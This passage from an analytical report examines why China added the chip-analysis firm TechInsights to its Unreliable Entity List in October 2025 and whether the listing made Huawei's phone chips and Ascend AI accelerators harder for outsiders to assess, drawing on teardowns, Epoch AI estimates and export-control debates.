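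The same is true of the view that China was answering American blacklisting with its own. The Wire China (2025) reported that the affiliates rule of 29 September had added more than 20,000 companies to the US Entity List, angered Beijing and helped bring about October's sudden breakdown in relations. When Washington listed more Chinese companies by name on 8 October, MOFCOM protested that the United States was overstretching national security and abusing export controls. But China could hardly have prepared its order in one day, so the affiliates rule is the more likely trigger. Hsiao, in *Beijing targets Qualcomm and TechInsights in widening tech crackdown*, grouped the listing with China's antitrust investigation of the American chip designer Qualcomm in the same period.

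The ministry did not call the October listing a response to anything, although it has described another measure that way. In June 2026, MOFCOM (2026) said that it had put ten American entities on its export-control list in response to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. But its silence in October is weak evidence against retaliation, because the Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List require the ministry to base a listing on the foreign entity's own conduct. This gave officials a legal reason to avoid the word "retaliation".

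The history of the list is better evidence that the wider conflict mattered. China did not list TechInsights after the Mate 60 Pro teardown in 2023 or after the discovery of the TSMC die in 2024, although that discovery did Huawei more practical harm than the 910C report. But JETRO's guide shows that until January 2025 the ministry had used the list against companies that sold arms to Taiwan. According to Han Kun, the first listed companies outside the defence industry were the clothing group PVH and the gene-sequencing company Illumina, in February 2025. By October the ministry was used to listing many kinds of company, and the trade fight gave it an occasion to list more.

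The explanations are therefore mostly compatible. Most likely, TechInsights' work on Huawei made it a target, and the confrontation with Washington determined when China acted. We can be fairly confident about the first part, because nothing else in the firm's known work fits the ministry's charges nearly as well. The second part is less certain because it relies on events happening close together in a month full of trade measures.

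Internal records of when officials first proposed the listing would be the most useful evidence of why China listed TechInsights. If they proposed it before 29 September, the affiliates rule cannot have prompted it. The terms of any future removal would also help, because removing the firm as part of a bargain with Washington would point to a different motive than removing it only after it stopped publishing on Huawei. If the ministry started including the data clause in orders against ordinary arms makers, CISTEC's inference would be much weaker.

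TechInsights has not offered its own explanation. It declined to comment to Bloomberg on the day of the listing and did not immediately reply to the South China Morning Post. It seems to have made no public statement about the listing since then, although it has continued to publish on Chinese chip companies.

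## Whether the listing made Chinese AI chips harder to assess

When China listed TechInsights, commentators disagreed about how much harder it would become for outsiders to learn about Chinese chips. According to Particle News, a news summary service, analysts warned that the listing would reduce visibility into China's chip supply chain. Tom's Hardware expected TechInsights to keep taking apart any Chinese device it could get, because the firm is outside China. Analysts cited by World Trade Scanner saw the listing as a warning to other consultancies, foreign and Chinese. The record up to December 2026 supports Tom's Hardware's prediction for phone chips. AI accelerators have been much harder to study, but they were already hard to study before the listing.

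### What the ban can reach

Under the order, a Chinese chip maker can no longer buy TechInsights' reports, and a distributor in Shenzhen cannot sell the firm an accelerator. The order also prohibits an engineer from telling TechInsights how many wafers a factory processes each month. Losing this kind of information may be the most serious effect, because research firms need sources in the supply chain to estimate yield or volume. TechInsights could also have less money for laboratory work without its Chinese customers, but it does not seem to have said how much of its revenue came from China.

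The order cannot stop TechInsights from buying a Huawei phone in another country and analysing it in Canada. It also does not apply to laboratories that China has not listed.

### Phone chips since the listing

TechInsights published its next important finding about Huawei two months after the listing. On 8 December 2025 it reported on the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's new Mate 80 phones, according to Reuters' *Huawei's latest handset uses improved China-made chip, report shows* (2025). Observers had guessed that SMIC made the chip with a 5nm process, a 6nm process or an improved version of N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process as N+3, SMIC's third generation of 7nm-class manufacturing. It also found N+3 "significantly less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes, meaning SMIC still packs its circuits less tightly.

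A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as approaching the 5nm class, which sounds more impressive than the measurements. In 2026, TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructed how SMIC makes the chip, layer by layer, including the full set of masks that carry the circuit patterns.

By then TechInsights had a competitor, SemiAnalysis, which in June 2026 announced a teardown laboratory in Oregon and published a study of the same chip, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). Ahmad and Wagner measured a wire pitch of 32.5nm in the chip's lowest wiring layer. The same layer has a pitch of 36nm in Intel's Panther Lake processors, which Intel makes on 18A, its most advanced process. SMIC's pitch is about 10% smaller, which puts it ahead on this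 one measure.

Ahmad and Wagner call the comparison true but cherry-picked. The lowest layer only connects transistors within a cell, the small block of circuitry that designers repeat across a chip. The number of transistors that fit on the chip also depends on cell size and the wiring above the cells. Intel has moved the power wiring to the back of the chip, leaving more room on the front, so its signal wires can be farther apart.

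Density is a better measure. Ahmad and Wagner calculate it from the areas of two common types of circuit and get 113 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3. TSMC's N6, an older process also derived from 7nm, has 108 million. N+3 is 38% less dense than the densest version of Intel's 18A, which implies about 184 million for that version.

SMIC reached N6's density without extreme ultraviolet machines. Its older machines cannot print lines 32.5nm apart, so it appears to use a method that turns each printed line into four, which adds steps, cost and chances for error. The chip is also inefficient. Apple's low-power processor core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, although part of that gap comes from Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's process.

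The two laboratories therefore agree on the main point, that N+3 is a real advance but falls short of 5nm. Outsiders have better evidence about this chip than they had about the Kirin 9000S in 2023, when most of the public evidence came from TechInsights. The listing did not cause this improvement. By June 2026 SemiAnalysis had been building its laboratory for a year and a half, so it must have started before the listing. SemiAnalysis also wrote that TechInsights had underinvested in equipment and that its private equity owners were selling it. SemiAnalysis is a competitor, but if it is right, TechInsights had problems unrelated to the listing.

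Ahmad and Wagner also found foreign parts. The memory in the Kirin 9030 Pro came from Samsung and was a current type rather than old stock. In the phones with more memory, some chips came from Samsung and others from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. One CXMT package was dated week 45 of 2025, about a month after the listing. If China hoped the listing would stop reports of foreign components in Huawei's products, it had not succeeded with phones.

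### Huawei's claims for the Kirin 9050 Pro

Huawei showed its next phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in a folding phone on 7 September 2026. It was the first to use LogicFolding, Huawei's name for splitting a processor's circuits between two stacked dies. On 30 September the analysis firm Kurnal Insights published photographs of both dies, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes a separate teardown by the Chinese technology channel Geekerwan, which had a laboratory slice the chip open.

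Huawei has been unusually open about this chip. Its semiconductor head, He Tingbo, gave density and power figures in a paper, and *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) reports the same claims. The table separates Huawei's claims from what outsiders found.

| Feature | Finding or claim | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each die | 11.13 × 10.84 mm | Kurnal's photographs | IT之家 |
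| Vertical connections to the base | About 80,000 | Geekerwan's teardown | Bùi |
| Process | N+3 for the computing die, N+2 for the cache die | Outside analysis, unconfirmed by Huawei or SMIC | Bùi |
| "Equivalent" density | 238 million transistors per mm², up from 155 million | Huawei's claim | IT之家 |
| Power at equal performance | Down 66% (AI unit), 58% (graphics) and 41% (fastest processor cores) | Huawei's claim | Li |

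Ahmad and Wagner explain that Huawei's figure of 238 million transistors per square millimetre for its new chip counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Spread over both dies, the figure is 119 million, so comparing Huawei's 238 million with the 184 million for Intel's 18A would wrongly suggest that SMIC had overtaken Intel. Huawei also counts differently from SemiAnalysis, which measured 113 million for the older Kirin 9030 Pro where Huawei gives 155 million. The new chip contains about 70% more silicon than the old one, so the gain comes from stacking more silicon and not from smaller transistors.

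Analysts cannot check the power figures from die photographs; they need to take measurements on a working phone. Huawei also says that the chip has no American-made components (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*). A teardown could check that claim, but it could not show whether SMIC made the dies with American machines.

### The Ascend 950

As of early December 2026, nobody outside China seems to have published a physical teardown of the Ascend 950, Huawei's newest accelerator. Samples are scarce because accelerators go mainly to data centres, though for a while many seemed likely to be exported. *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* (Uko, 2026) reported in July that Huawei planned to sell clusters of 8,192 Ascend 950s in South Korea. By September Huawei had shelved its international rollout because it could not meet demand at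 home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout* (Shilov, 2026).

The ban may have made it harder for TechInsights to get an Ascend 950 sample, but the lack of a public teardown is weak evidence of that. TechInsights did not find the TSMC die in the Ascend 910B until about two years after that chip came out, and the Ascend 950 had been in mass production for less than a year by December 2026. SemiAnalysis, which China did not list in October 2025, has so far only promised Ascend teardowns. Private teardowns may also exist, since these firms sell their findings to clients first.

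Without a teardown, outsiders depend on Huawei, the Chinese press and indirect tests. Huawei publishes performance figures and release dates, most recently in the plans covered in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* (Shilov, 2026). But Tom's Hardware noted that when Huawei announced the 950, it did not disclose which foundry would make the chip or how it would manufacture the memory. TrendForce repeats the common claim that SMIC makes the chip on its N+3 process, citing the Chinese financial site eastmoney.com. The claim is probably right, because TSMC stopped making the earlier dies in 2024 and SMIC is the obvious replacement. However, outsiders also assumed that SMIC made the 910B, when TSMC had made at least some of its dies.

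Indirect tests have settled how many computing dies are in the 950PR, the first version of the chip. *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, from the investor newsletter Convequity, had guessed one. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, tested a working 950PR for SemiAnalysis in October, timing every step as each core read through a long chain of memory addresses. Cores on the same die should have similar delays, and the cores fell into two groups, which indicates two dies. A test like this needs only access to a running chip, but it cannot identify the foundry.

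The type of memory in the 950PR is still in dispute. Huawei calls it high-bandwidth memory, and so do Shan and Patel. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI computing, thinks the chip probably uses something closer to the cheaper low-power memory found in phones, because it has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth. Epoch also argues that CXMT made too little high-bandwidth memory in early 2026 to supply hundreds of thousands of chips, and that a "purported image" of the 950PR shows the memory too far from the computing dies for the high-bandwidth kind. Chinese press reports relayed by TrendForce fit this view, since they describe the memory of the later 950DT as high-bandwidth memory but that of the 950PR only as a lower-cost system. Epoch's case is stronger, but X-rays and a cut through the package would be much better evidence than a photograph of uncertain origin.

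### Estimates made without the chip

Researchers can learn a good deal about China's computing capacity without physically examining a chip. Epoch's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), for example, estimates that the Horinger site, in Inner Mongolia, has roughly 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the world's largest for AI.

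Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page explains that analysts use satellite images to see when a building is finished and whether its cooling fans are turning. They estimate its electrical power from the cooling equipment, then convert that into computing capacity using the efficiency of the chips they think are inside. In November 2026 this method gave estimates of 170 megawatts and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a common unit.

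The last step is the weakest, because satellite images don't show which chips are in the building. Epoch estimates that Horinger uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and it assumes 950DTs for a building due in 2028. By its figures, the earlier buildings provide about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and the new one adds about 270. Some of the difference may come from the method, because Epoch took the new building's chip count from a report and not from its cooling equipment. Even so, a building with the same fans could hold quite different amounts of computing power, depending on its chips.

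Epoch's estimate of Huawei's total production also depends on what is inside the chips. It expects 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and builds up the number from the memory available for each type:

- 750,000 950PRs with memory that is not the high-bandwidth kind
- 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled high-bandwidth memory

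The estimate for the 910C relies on a teardown that found Samsung memory in the chip. Epoch reasons that Huawei would use the rest of its Samsung stockpile for more 910Cs, because the memory does not suit the 950DT. Estimates made a year later therefore still rely on research from before the listing, and nobody has published a similar finding for the 950.

### What a mistake would cost

Policymakers use estimates of Huawei's output to decide which American chips China may buy. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. If analysts overestimate Huawei's output, Washington may conclude that export controls have failed and allow sales that help China far more than expected. If they underestimate it, American companies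 may lose sales to preserve a smaller advantage than Washington believes it has.

A moderate error in estimating Huawei's output would probably not change this argument. Epoch puts Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch's range. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million H200s would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at that rate, or more than a year and a half if Huawei were producing twice as much.

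Some numbers in the debate are much less reliable. The Council also wrote that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's. On Epoch's figures, a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be nearly four times Nvidia's output that year. The two claims are hard to reconcile, though the Council may have started from a much lower base.

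Officials who enforce export controls need to know who made a part and when, which even a good estimate of total output does not show. The mistaken belief that SMIC had made the 910B's dies hid the diversion of chips from TSMC. The 950DT could raise a similar question about memory, since foreign memory made after the American restrictions of late 2024 would point to smuggling. Satellite images and timing tests cannot show who made a part or when.

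The American government may know more about China's computing power than the public does. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the government secretly keeps a credible estimate, but argues that the government cannot know how China uses that power unless providers have to identify their customers.

### Signs of deterrence

Deterrence is the hardest prediction to test, because analysts who drop Chinese contacts and contacts who stop answering messages have little reason to announce it. There is more public evidence of activity than of retreat. SemiAnalysis and Epoch published detailed work on Huawei in 2026, and Geekerwan had a laboratory cut open a Huawei chip within weeks of its release. Information about accelerators also continued to leave China. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* used a leaked transcript and supply-chain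 data to assess Huawei's AI systems.

But the ban was least likely to affect most of this work, because it relies on phones that anyone can buy and on satellite images, which don't require Chinese contacts. If the listing frightened anyone, it was probably people inside China who used to supply foreign research firms with production figures or hardware not sold to the public. Their withdrawal would show only slowly, for example as wider ranges in estimates of SMIC's yield or a longer wait for the first Ascend 950 teardown.
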